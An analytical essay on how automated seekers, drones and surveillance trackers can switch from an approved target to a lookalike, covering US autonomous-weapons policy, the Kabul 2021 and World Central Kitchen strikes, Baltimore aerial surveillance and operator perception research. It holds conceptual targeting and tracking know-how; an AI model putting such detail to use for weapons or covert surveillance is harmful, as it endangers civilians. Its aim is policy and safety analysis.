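The crew had no automatic seeker, but they did what a seeker does when it locks on after launch. They searched around a displaced point for an object that matched a general description and took the best match available. A seeker with a 300 m basket centred on the field would not have had the right building in view. Better images might have revealed the hospital's markings, but the crew could also have caught the error without knowing that the building was a hospital, simply by treating the disagreement between the coordinates and the description as a reason to stop.

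The check at Bagram was well suited to catching this kind of error because it concerned the building the crew was actually aiming at. A second review of the evidence for striking the intelligence headquarters would have confirmed the original decision without revealing that the crew was aiming at the hospital. An automatic comparison of the final aim point with the list of protected sites would probably have caught the error, but this works only for objects on the list, so it would not protect the second pickup truck.

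### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use drones that can complete an attack without a radio link. Published accounts describe the drones' abilities and success rates in some detail, but give no reliable count of how often they hit something other than the object the operator marked.

The available figures measure how often drones succeed rather than how often they switch targets. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit a target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a terminal guidance module, says the module improves success by up to four times. Even if both figures are accurate, they mainly reflect how many more drones get through jamming. A drone that switched to a similar military vehicle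 and destroyed it could count as a success.

Failures are also hard to record. Once the link is down, the operator no longer receives the drone's video, and the explosion destroys whatever the drone stored on board. A second drone watching from above may show which vehicle was hit, but not whether the first drone lost its target, switched to another or had the wrong one from the start.

At 100 km/h, a drone needs 18 seconds to cover its last 500 m, and a truck moving at 15 m/s can travel 270 m in that time. As the drone closes from 500 m to 50 m, the truck's image becomes ten times as long and wide, so the software has to keep updating its stored picture of the truck. A passing vehicle could replace the truck in that picture. This risk is small if the target is parked in an open field.

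Manufacturers now advertise the ability to find a target again. Helsing, a German company that supplies drones to Ukraine, says its HX-2 drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection, and that a human remains involved in critical decisions. If the claim is accurate, the drone can recover after briefly losing sight of a target, when a simpler drone would have missed. But the human may have based the decision on the vehicle as it looked before the interruption, leaving the software alone to judge whether the vehicle it finds afterwards is the same one.

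Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes several weapons that divide this work differently. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, although operators usually piloted them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their paths after losing the signal, and their onboard software could identify and prioritize targets.

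In Spiderweb, guidance that switched from one parked bomber to the next would still have been tracking a target in the selected group, so the results are weak evidence of how safe such guidance would be against a single vehicle in a town.

Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can find, select and attack targets without any operator. It may therefore have no individually approved target to lose.

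### How US policy classifies these weapons

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced on 25 January 2023. The two versions differ on what a weapon may do after losing contact. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

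The classification depends on a weapon's intended use, not on how reliably it keeps to the target, so a missile built to hit the selected truck is semi-autonomous even if it sometimes hits another. An identity switch would be a malfunction and would not make the weapon autonomous.

#### Procedures instead of a sensor check

The definition explicitly includes "fire and forget" munitions and those that lock on after launch, provided they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are the selected ones. Under the directive, operators are supposed to launch the weapon when no lookalike of the approved truck is nearby, because the seeker is not required to tell them apart.

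This can work well for a ship on an empty sea or a tank column in a desert, but it is less convincing for a pickup truck near a town. With four similar vehicles per square kilometre and a 300 m search radius, even a perfectly accurate launch leaves other candidates in the basket about two times out of three. A crew could wait for the truck to reach an emptier road, use a smaller basket or choose a weapon that locks on before launch. If none of these were possible, a 32% chance of having no other candidates in the basket might be the best the crew could get. The directive sets no minimum probability, so its wording leaves unclear whether a weapon used this way still counts as semi-autonomous.

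The classification affects whether a weapon needs senior review. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". Scharre, who led the drafting of the directive's 2012 version, welcomes this requirement in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his annotated copy of the directive, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they may attack something other than the intended target. But weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use are exempt from the review, so a missile that locks on after launch can be fielded without this check at senior level, even though it can make the same error.

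Such a missile still has to undergo testing and a legal review. The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and it lists decoys, jamming and lost communications among the possible causes of failure, so a good test could include lookalikes in the basket. It also requires officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but does not specify them. The goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and the directive states explicitly that this does not mean the lowest possible level.

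The senior review may also be less of a safeguard than it appears. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson in 2019, no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. It adds that the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets out a process for approving weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

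#### Which group did the operator select?

The 2023 version defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not as a model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document, because people had disagreed about how broad a "group" could be. Under the current wording, a weapon does not count as semi-autonomous if the operator selects "all tanks of this type in the valley."

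The definition does not specify how a group keeps its identity over time. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At 30 km/h, a tank could have driven 10 km in 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search more than 300 km² and could easily find tanks that were never part of the group. They would then be selecting targets by type, which the definition excludes.

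A weapon's classification can also depend on how a force uses it. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which by some measures could operate autonomously. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision to attack. This rule makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice, but it ensures that the drone attacks the approved target only if the drone stays on the same object after the operator approves the attack.

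#### When the weapon should stop

Several general rules in the directive apply to both kinds of weapon. One requires a system to complete its attack within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more operator input. The area limit was added in 2023 and could restrict how large an area a missile searches.

This rule would help when a seeker finds nothing, or when the software detects that two candidates are nearly tied. It would not stop a confident but mistaken match, because the system would detect no problem. A seeker that reports only its best match, as many trackers do, would trigger the rule less often than one that keeps the rival candidates. If the link is down, the weapon cannot ask the operator, so it has to end the attack when it detects a problem.

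The directive also requires "transparent feedback on system status". A display that shows a steady lock arguably satisfies this, even if the software rated another truck almost as highly. The directive does not require the weapon to show how close the two ratings were.

A strike on the wrong truck fits the directive's term "unintended engagement", which covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The 2012 version covered force that damaged such people or objects. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording covers fewer cases of unintended harm, such as civilian suffering caused by damage to infrastructure. A Pentagon official told the organization that the change was meant to broaden the definition. A strike caused by an identity switch falls under both versions because the weapon uses force against the wrong object and damages it.

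#### The lost-communications clause

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the system did not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorized human operator had not previously selected. The 2023 version omits this clause.

Removing the rule did not make every such drone acceptable. A drone intended to choose a new target after losing contact has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text a weapon with any such mode cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The drone generally needs the senior review unless another exemption applies, such as one for defending ships or bases. The old version also let officials approve weapons that departed from the rule. The removal mainly eliminated a clear design requirement that engineers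 and testers could apply directly.

Even the old clause would have allowed a drone to finish an attack on a truck that the operator had marked. The clause was less clear about a drone that lost the truck and searched for it again. The designer could say that the drone was looking for a target already selected, but if it found the lookalike, it would have engaged a vehicle that nobody had selected, which the clause was meant to prevent. A stricter rule could require the drone to break off if it loses sight of the target for longer than a set time while the link is down. This would prevent some wrong strikes but cause more misses, and an opponent could exploit it by jamming the link and using smoke.

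### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the public text.

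The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not mention seekers, baskets or lost links. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do this for a drone that has lost its link, so a new directive would have to explain whether limits set before launch are enough. Just Security recommends a modest update that clarifies the existing definitions, including how tightly a target group must be bounded.

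The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would restore the lost-communications rule and extend it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The wording covers classes and types of target as well as individual ones, so it could be read as allowing a weapon to choose its own target within a class the operator had already selected. In the bridge example, the rule's effect would depend on whether the operator had selected one truck or a type of truck.

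Schiff's bill also defines semi-autonomous weapons without mentioning the acquisition basket. Makers of missiles that lock on after launch could no longer cite a passage that expressly accepts reliance on procedures, though the definition would not automatically exclude their missiles. Another provision would require a weapon to give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of its data. A natural way to comply would be to warn the operator when two trucks match the target almost equally well, as long as the link is working.

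Congress has also considered a measure that could help establish how often these errors happen. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require weapons to record target selection data. If the military recorded each time a seeker locked onto the wrong vehicle, including in tests and when an operator corrected the error in time, it could calculate the rate missing from accounts of the war in Ukraine.

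## Following people and vehicles over long periods

A missile has to stay on the right target for a few minutes, but surveillance may follow a car or a person for hours before anyone decides on a strike or an arrest. Trackers rarely hold an object that long without a break, so software and analysts join short pieces of track into one history. A wrong join attributes one person's movements to another, and people who read the history later may treat those movements as evidence.

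### From fragments to a history

Some aircraft carry cameras that film a whole city at once, usually at one or two images per second, according to *Vehicle Tracking in Wide Area Motion Imagery via Stochastic Progressive Association* (2017). Researchers call the footage wide-area motion imagery. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) uses a public recording that covers about 35 km² at 1.25 images per second, in which each vehicle is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels.

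At that size, cars look much the same, so most trackers search for movement instead, by aligning successive images and marking whatever has changed. *Exploring Local Context for Multi-target Tracking in Wide Area Aerial Surveillance* (2016) points out that this method misses slow or stopped cars, sometimes for a long time. A track can therefore end when a car stops at a red light, and the software may start a new one when the car pulls away.

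Track stitching joins these fragments by checking whether the place, time and speed at which one ends fit the start of another. It often works on recorded video, so it can also use what happened after the gap. Stitching works well at a traffic light, where cars usually leave in the order they arrived, but badly at a car park, where they can leave in any order and after any delay.

Suppose a pickup visits a rocket workshop in the morning and enters a car park at noon. An hour later, a similar pickup that belongs to a plumber leaves the car park, and the software joins its track to the first pickup's. The history now shows a single pickup that went from the workshop to the plumber's home. Every image is genuine and every position is correct, so an analyst who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong.

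More video of the morning doesn't make the join between the morning and afternoon tracks more reliable. If that join has an 80% chance of being right, there is an 80% chance that the afternoon truck is the one from the workshop, whether analysts saw that truck there once or ten times. But if the history appears as one continuous line, readers can't see that its second half depends on the join.

The error can also affect other people. If analysts mark the plumber's home as a rocket crew's house, they may start to suspect anyone who parks there. The tracks of those visitors could be entirely correct, so checking them would not reveal the error in the car park.

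### How often re-identification picks the wrong person

When position doesn't help, a system can compare appearance. In the usual test of re-identification, researchers give the system a picture of a person and a gallery of pictures, mostly from other cameras. The system ranks the gallery by similarity to the first picture. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top-ranked picture shows the right person.

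*Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports this figure for a new model on several datasets. The last column below shows the chance of getting five joins in a row right, assuming each is as hard as those in the test and independent of the others.

| Dataset | Top match right | Top match wrong | Five joins all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market1501 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 84% |
| VC-Clothes | 90.2% | 9.8% | 60% |
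| CUHK03 | 87.7% | 12.3% | 52% |
| MSMT17 | 86.8% | 13.2% | 49% |

Even a good matcher thus becomes unreliable over a long history if it relies on appearance alone. Real systems can reduce the errors by ruling out people who could not have reached the second camera in time. But they can also perform worse than in these tests, which normally guarantee that the right person is in the gallery. If the person being followed stayed inside a building, every possible match is wrong, and the system has to reject every candidate.

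The VC-Clothes dataset tests whether a system can recognize people after they change clothes, but its pictures come from a video game. According to *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026), it contains 512 characters in four scenes. Two datasets of real people are smaller. One has 221 people in two outfits each, and the other has 152 people in up to 14 outfits each. Results also depend on the test mode. In the hardest mode, a person never wears the same clothes in the search picture and the gallery. In the general mode, some gallery pictures show the same outfit, so a system may find the right person by matching the clothes.

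Matching a drone's view to a street camera's is harder, since the drone's image may show little more than a head and shoulders. The largest real-image dataset that *HiHR* (2026) uses for this task has about 100,000 pictures of 1,615 people, taken by drones, fixed cameras and body-worn cameras. *SAS-VPReID* (2026), on very distant views, explains that methods for recognizing people who have changed clothes often rely on cues such as body shape. These cues may fail when the picture is blurred or the person covers only a few pixels.

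All of these tests use people, so the error rates do not carry over to two pickups of the same make and colour.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had attacked the airport, and the military expected another attack. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) concluded that the people involved genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. They based that belief mainly on how they interpreted intelligence and the car's movements over eight hours.

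Intelligence had indicated that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla and that the group was linked to a compound. Up to six drones watched the compound that morning. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. and that drones followed it until the strike at 4:53 p.m. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an American aid group.

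In *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, Khan (2023) describes how analysts interpreted what they saw. The New York Times had earlier reconstructed Ahmadi's day from video and interviews.

| What the drones showed | How the military read it | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at a building | A visit to an ISIS-K safe house | Collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
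| Men loading the boot | Explosives | Taking water home to his family |
| An "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid surveillance | Driving colleagues to and from work |

A reporter asked McKenzie whether the military had followed the wrong Corolla from the beginning, rather than confusing one car with another along the way. He replied that they had selected this car because of its movement at the compound and had tracked it throughout the day. On this account, the military matched a report about a white Corolla to the wrong white Corolla at the start, then tracked that car without an identity switch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general, called the "correlation of the intelligence" with what people were seeing inaccurate, according to Vergun's *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*.

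McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, because the team had watched the car for eight hours and compared what it saw with the intelligence. But unbroken video could establish only that the car at 4:53 p.m. was the one from 8:52 a.m. Confirming that it was the car in the warning required separate evidence, such as the number plate, the driver's name or the identity of the people he visited.

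Comparing the video with incoming intelligence could even strengthen the mistake. At 11:19 a.m., men unloaded bags and jugs from the car. At about the same time, the military learned that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. Leaders at the airport had received more than 60 pieces of threat intelligence in the 36 hours before the strike, and the car made many stops, so such a coincidence was not unlikely. A team that already suspected Ahmadi would have seen it as confirmation. Said found that confirmation bias was one of the causes and recommended procedures to reduce it.

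Wanting to keep track of the target also affected the timing. According to Khan, one interviewee told investigators that new intelligence had indicated the attack would be delayed until the next day, but military personnel worried that they could lose the target.

Rockets did hit the airport the next day. Khan reports that the launch site was about 200 m from the suspected compound, and that Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. The warning may therefore have been accurate but about another car, although white Toyotas are too common in Kabul for the match to prove this.

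### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli forces in Gaza struck three cars of the charity World Central Kitchen (WCK) and killed seven people. The forces had transferred their suspicion from armed guards to aid workers who had been standing near them, whereas in Kabul suspicion stayed on one car all day. One of the dead was Australian, and Australia appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. Binskin had no power to compel evidence, but he watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video, without sound. The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) contains his reconstruction.

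The charity was bringing eight truckloads of food to a warehouse. On the way, a locally hired guard on top of one truck fired into the air, and an Israeli brigade officer took this as a sign that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. The trucks then entered the warehouse, while the WCK cars parked outside with the guards' vehicle. For about ten minutes, 15 to 20 people moved around the cars, including two to four gunmen. Brigade officers asked to strike the cars, but higher command refused because the aid convoy was too close.

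Then the group split up. The guards' vehicle drove north with the gunmen in it, and the three WCK cars drove west towards the coast. One drone followed the guards for about three minutes, until up to four gunmen got out and entered another warehouse. The military gave up targeting them because there was too little time before they went inside. The WCK cars turned south on the coast road, where the strikes hit them between 11:09 and 11:13 p.m.

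#### Who the operators thought was in the cars

The accounts differ on what the operators believed after the stop. The Israel Defense Forces' *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) states that a commander "mistakenly assumed" the gunmen were in the accompanying vehicles. Binskin adds that a drone operator mistakenly reported seeing a WCK driver put a gun into one of the cars. Gulf News' *Israel admits errors in Gaza aid worker killings* reports that the object was apparently a bag.

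The Jerusalem Post, reporting on a military briefing, gives a different explanation. The warehouse had hidden which vehicles and people were coming and going. The drone unit thought the vehicles leaving were not the ones that had arrived, or that about four Hamas members had joined or taken over the convoy, so it believed the order not to attack no longer applied.

If the unit really thought these were different cars, it had failed to re-identify them after an occlusion. That is harder to understand if, as Binskin reports, the WCK cars were parked outside the warehouse, where the drones could see them. His account fits better with the operators knowing which cars they were following but being wrong about who had got in.

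The officers could have used the video to test that assumption. Two to four gunmen had been near the cars, and up to four got out at the northern warehouse, so the guards' vehicle could have carried all of them. If the officers had compared these counts, the supposed gun in the WCK car would have been the main remaining reason to think it carried a gunman. But Gulf News reports that when a reporter asked Major General Yoav Har-Even, who led the Israeli investigation, what had happened to the gunman on the truck, he could not explain.

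The military's later account is harder to reconcile with Binskin's. The military decided against a criminal investigation in August 2026. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) placed the armed guards in WCK's own vehicles and did not mention a separate vehicle going north. It also listed the cars' departure from their agreed route as one reason for suspicion. Binskin found that the brigade had decided to strike before the cars turned south, so the turn could not have influenced the decision. His account gives more detail about the vehicles, and the order of events supports his account of the route.

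#### From one car to the next

Two survivors of the first strike ran to the second car, and two survivors of the second strike ran to the third. The strikes were about two minutes apart. Har-Even said the drone team saw people run from the first car into the second and decided to hit the second car. The brigade made no new identification for either of the last two cars, which broke the military's rules. Binskin attributes six of the seven deaths to this violation.

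The Jerusalem Post reports that the unit had what it considered a positive identification only for the first car and relied more on conjecture for the others. Even if a gunman had been in the first car, the people who escaped from it could have been anyone in the group, and their arrival at the second car was not evidence about the passengers already in it.

None of these accounts identifies automatic tracking as a cause. The brigade and the drone operator had not received the details of the convoy's plan, and the charity's logos on the car roofs were not visible at night. Better tracking of the cars would not have helped, because the error was in linking the gunmen to the cars. The operators needed to follow the people as well, or to treat every car as unidentified once the group had broken up.

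### Baltimore and what a warrant covers

Police use similar methods to work backwards from a crime. A federal appeals court described one such program in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (4th Cir. 2021). In 2020, planes over Baltimore photographed about 32 square miles every second, covering around 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. By agreement, each person or vehicle appeared as a single pixel. After a shooting or robbery, contractors tracked the people and vehicles that had been at the scene, both forwards and backwards in time. Their reports could include the places these people visited and the tracks of others they met.

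Analysts cannot tell from a single pixel whether the dot leaving a crowded junction is the one that entered it. The planes flew only in daylight, so analysts also needed other evidence to connect one day's movements to the next. The contract provided for links to street cameras and number-plate readers, which could confirm a doubtful match between tracks or identify a dot as a particular car. If the match was wrong, these cameras would supply a clear picture and plate number for the wrong person.

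A plate number is much better evidence of a vehicle's identity than a pixel in an image, but police can still match it to the wrong vehicle. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers held a family at gunpoint after a plate reader flagged their car as stolen. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. Newer camera networks, such as the one run by the American company Flock Safety, also let police search for a car by make, colour or details such as a roof rack. These searches help when no plate is visible, but they can return lookalikes.

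#### A warrant for one car

In June 2021 the Fourth Circuit ruled 8–7 against the Baltimore program. The court held that looking at the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, because police could deduce so much from the whole of a person's movements. It also held that looking at the data without a warrant was unlawful. The program had already ended, but police still held material from about 200 cases.

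The ruling leaves open what a warrant would cover if a track moved to someone else. The Fourth Amendment requires warrants to describe their target specifically. Suppose a judge lets police follow the car that left a shooting at 2:05 p.m., and the track switches to another car as the two pass under a bridge. The warrant describes the first car, so police are now following the second driver without a judge having considered any evidence against that person.

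An older case from the same city suggests how a court might treat the mistake. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), Baltimore police had a warrant for a third-floor flat and also searched the one next door, because they believed the floor had only one flat. The US Supreme Court accepted the search because the mistake was reasonable, but said the officers had to stop once they had notice that they might be in the wrong flat.

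By analogy, police could rely on a track until they had reason to doubt it. An officer who is shown that a join has a 71% chance of being right has notice of the risk, which an unbroken line alone would not give. A department could therefore be in a better legal position if its software doesn't display uncertainty. A judge could avoid this by requiring police, as a condition of the warrant, to keep a record of close rival matches and to confirm the car independently, for instance by its plate, before following it past a doubtful join.

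Police could instead follow both cars until they know which is the right one. That protects the investigation, but it means watching at least one person with no known connection to the crime, so a judge should approve it in advance. A commander who assigns drones to follow a suspect has the same choice and could set the same conditions, even where no warrant is needed.

Whether a wrong join can be corrected later depends on which images police keep. In early 2021 Baltimore and its contractor deleted all but 14.2% of the images. For each case they kept images from 15 minutes before the first point on a track to 15 minutes after the last, but only of the area within a quarter of a mile of any point on the track. The deletion protected the privacy of everyone else in the city, but a defendant trying to show that the track had switched from one car to another would need to see where the first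 car went. At 15 m/s, a car driving directly away from the track's path would leave the retained area in about 27 seconds.

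## What a supervising operator notices and when the system should ask again

An operator supervising an automatic tracker may be the last person able to notice that it has moved to the wrong object. In experiments, people often forget which object is which even while they follow all of them. A military display makes the error harder to notice, because the marker stays steady and its number doesn't change. A system that asks for a fresh decision whenever a track becomes doubtful is therefore safer than one that relies on the operator to spot the switch. The questions do take time, and some targets will escape.

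### Following objects but losing their identities

Psychologists study this ability with a task called multiple object tracking. A participant sees identical dots, some of which flash or change colour to mark them as targets. Then all the dots look the same and move around for several seconds. When they stop, the participant picks out the targets. To test identity as well, researchers number the targets at the start, hide the numbers while the dots move, and ask the participant to restore them at the end.

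The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn reported in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004) that people are poor at recalling the identities of targets they have tracked successfully. According to Ayare and Srivastava's summary of one of the results in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (2024), participants could still pick out 70% of the targets after ten seconds but gave the right number for only 30% of them.

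Ayare and Srivastava then ran two experiments. In the first, 13 people followed between one and eight targets among 14 dots for five seconds at a time. They were worse at identifying targets than at following them, and the gap was statistically clear with four or more targets. But the dots could cross and overlap, so participants might have confused two dots as they met.

The second experiment, with 12 people, kept all the dots at least four degrees of visual angle apart, about two fingers' width at arm's length. The dots changed places quickly, at a speed at which each participant had previously followed every target. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* reports identity errors of 5.8% with two targets, 15.4% with three and 20.0% with four, counting only trials in which the participant lost no target. The result for two targets is too weak to show that the true rate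 is above zero. The researchers chose movements likely to cause confusion, so these rates are for difficult cases.

*The Role of Spatial Configuration in Multiple Identity Tracking* reports a similar gap. In one of its experiments, 18 participants followed targets with 99.0% accuracy but often confused the four identities. Identification accuracy was 80.8% for targets that had not crossed and 75.3% for the critical target in a crossing.

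Jiang, Matuk and colleagues (2026) review such research in *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* and conclude that people can usually follow three or four objects as a set, but only one or two if they must remember which is which. Crowding and speed make following harder. Eye movements may help explain why keeping track of identities is so hard. In *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking*, Hyönä, Li and Oksama (2019) found that people who have to keep identities apart tend to look from one target to the next, presumably to refresh their memory of each. While they look at one, their memory of where each of the others is can go out of date.

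These findings matter most for an operator who watches several similar vehicles under different authorizations, such as one truck approved for a strike and three approved only for surveillance. They give little reason to expect that an operator watching a single truck will confuse it with another while it stays in plain view. But the dots in these experiments were never hidden, and an operator watching only one truck can still lose track of which one it is if it and a lookalike disappear together, for example under a bridge.

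### Why the display hides the switch

Laboratory participants had to remember the numbers because the researchers hid them. A tracking display keeps a number next to each object, so the operator has less to remember. But the operator can't use that number to check the tracker, because the tracker assigned it.

After a switch between lookalikes, nothing on the screen looks wrong. To catch it, the operator would have to remember a detail of the first truck, such as a dent, and notice that the truck now being tracked doesn't have it. An operator who was looking at another track when the trucks came out may not get another chance to see them side by side.

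Puscas (2022) notes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that a remote operator's sensory connection with the machine runs through an interface. Puscas lists both over-trust and under-trust as risks of working with autonomous systems. An operator who trusts the marker too much will accept the wrong truck, and one who trusts the system too little may ignore a correct warning.

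The dot experiments don't measure over-trust, because the participants had no automatic marker to rely on. Researchers could test for over-trust in a simulator by occasionally moving the marker from the target vehicle to a lookalike while both are hidden, then recording how many operators notice and how long they take. Comparing them with a second group that followed the same vehicles without a marker would show whether the marker makes people less watchful.

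### Whether a machine would do better

Human mistakes are also an argument for giving machines more of the work. Trabucco and Heller argue in *Beyond the Ban* that autonomous weapons may eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers in at least some situations. Heller considers this only a matter of time in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

Trabucco and Heller give evidence of how people misidentify targets. They write that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and armoured fighting vehicles lost. Heat, noise, fear and lack of sleep all impair soldiers' judgment, whereas machines don't get tired or frightened. Soldiers who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to take an unknown vehicle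 for an enemy one, and people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

But most of this evidence concerns misclassification. Trabucco and Heller discuss two scenarios. In one, soldiers might mistake a civilian truck for a military one. In the other, which really happened, American soldiers mistook the sickles of women cutting grass for guns. The Afghan casualty figure comes from CNA (2018), which also describes a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. In these cases, the shooters were looking at the people they meant to hit but misjudged them. A better classifier might have prevented these mistakes, but it would not prevent an identity switch.

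The casualty figures are also shares rather than error rates. Suppose two forces each make 1,000 strikes. The first harms civilians in four strikes, two of them because of misidentification. The second harms civilians in 100 strikes, ten of them because of misidentification. Misidentification accounts for 50% of the first force's harmful strikes and only 10% of the second's, yet the second force misidentifies its targets five times as often. Likewise, friendly fire's share of vehicle losses in the Gulf War was high partly because all other causes destroyed only eight vehicles.

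The conditions differ too. To show what machines can already do, Trabucco and Heller cite a security system that scans people as they pass through a doorway or turnstile and identifies the type of weapon they are carrying with nearly 95% accuracy. Soldiers in combat have to identify people at a distance, often under fire.

Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared people and machines. They propose listing the mental tasks that each legal rule requires, then measuring how well each performs them. For the civilian truck, they list four tasks: recognizing that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and what it is carrying. The bridge example requires a fifth task, establishing that this is the same truck as before.

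On that task, machines probably have the advantage while the objects stay visible and far apart. A computer can update every position in every frame, but people have to divide their attention. In the laser-scanner test of small drones, neither tracking method switched identities while the drones stayed more than 5 m apart. People made identity errors with only three or four dots that never came close to each other, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. The machine's advantage shrinks after a long occlusion, because neither a person nor a computer can tell two identical trucks apart without new information.

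A person with several sources can still make the wrong decision, as Ramos (2026) describes in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized fire, but it went to the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the decision. The same division of work would suit an identity switch. Software can calculate that two pairings are nearly tied, and a person can look for evidence that settles which truck is which.

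### How the Johns Hopkins method lowers confidence

To flag a doubtful identity, the system must record how doubtful it is. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) describes a method that lowers confidence in two objects' identities when their tracks become hard to tell apart, and keeps it low until new evidence arrives.

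The system first compares the tracks using the normalized distance between them. If each track has a position and velocity in three dimensions, the system marks the pair as ambiguous when the squared distance is below 10.645 and removes the mark when the squared distance exceeds 12.592. Using two limits prevents the pair from switching rapidly between the two states.

In the bridge example, position along the road is the only measurement, and limits based on the same percentages would be 2.71 and 3.84. While the trucks are hidden, their predicted positions are 6 m apart, each with a standard deviation of 4 m. The squared distance is

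6² / (4² + 4²) ≈ 1.1

so the tracks are ambiguous. Once the trucks are back in view, 2.4 m apart, the camera might fix each position to within a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The squared distance then rises to 11.5, and the system treats them as two separate tracks again. Their identities remain mixed, however.

Farrell illustrates the mixing with two tracks that cross. Call the two possible identities "hostile" and "civilian". Before the crossing, the evidence gives the first track a 90% chance of being hostile and a 10% chance of being civilian, and the second track the reverse. Afterwards, the system can't tell which evidence belongs to which track, so it combines them:

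- Both point to hostile: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Both point to civilian: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- They point to different identities: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The system assigns this result to both tracks. To turn the result into a probability, it divides the 0.82 equally, which gives each track a 0.09 + 0.41 = 50% chance of being hostile. The tracks keep this figure after they separate. If a sensor later finds the second track 90% likely to be civilian, that track's estimate returns to 90%.

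Farrell adds that the system can then deduce that the first track is the hostile one, which would speed up the targeting decision. This works only if no other vehicle is involved. If the approved truck stayed under the bridge and a third truck drove out, the system would label a vehicle that nobody had examined as hostile. Requiring evidence about the truck itself would be safer for a strike.

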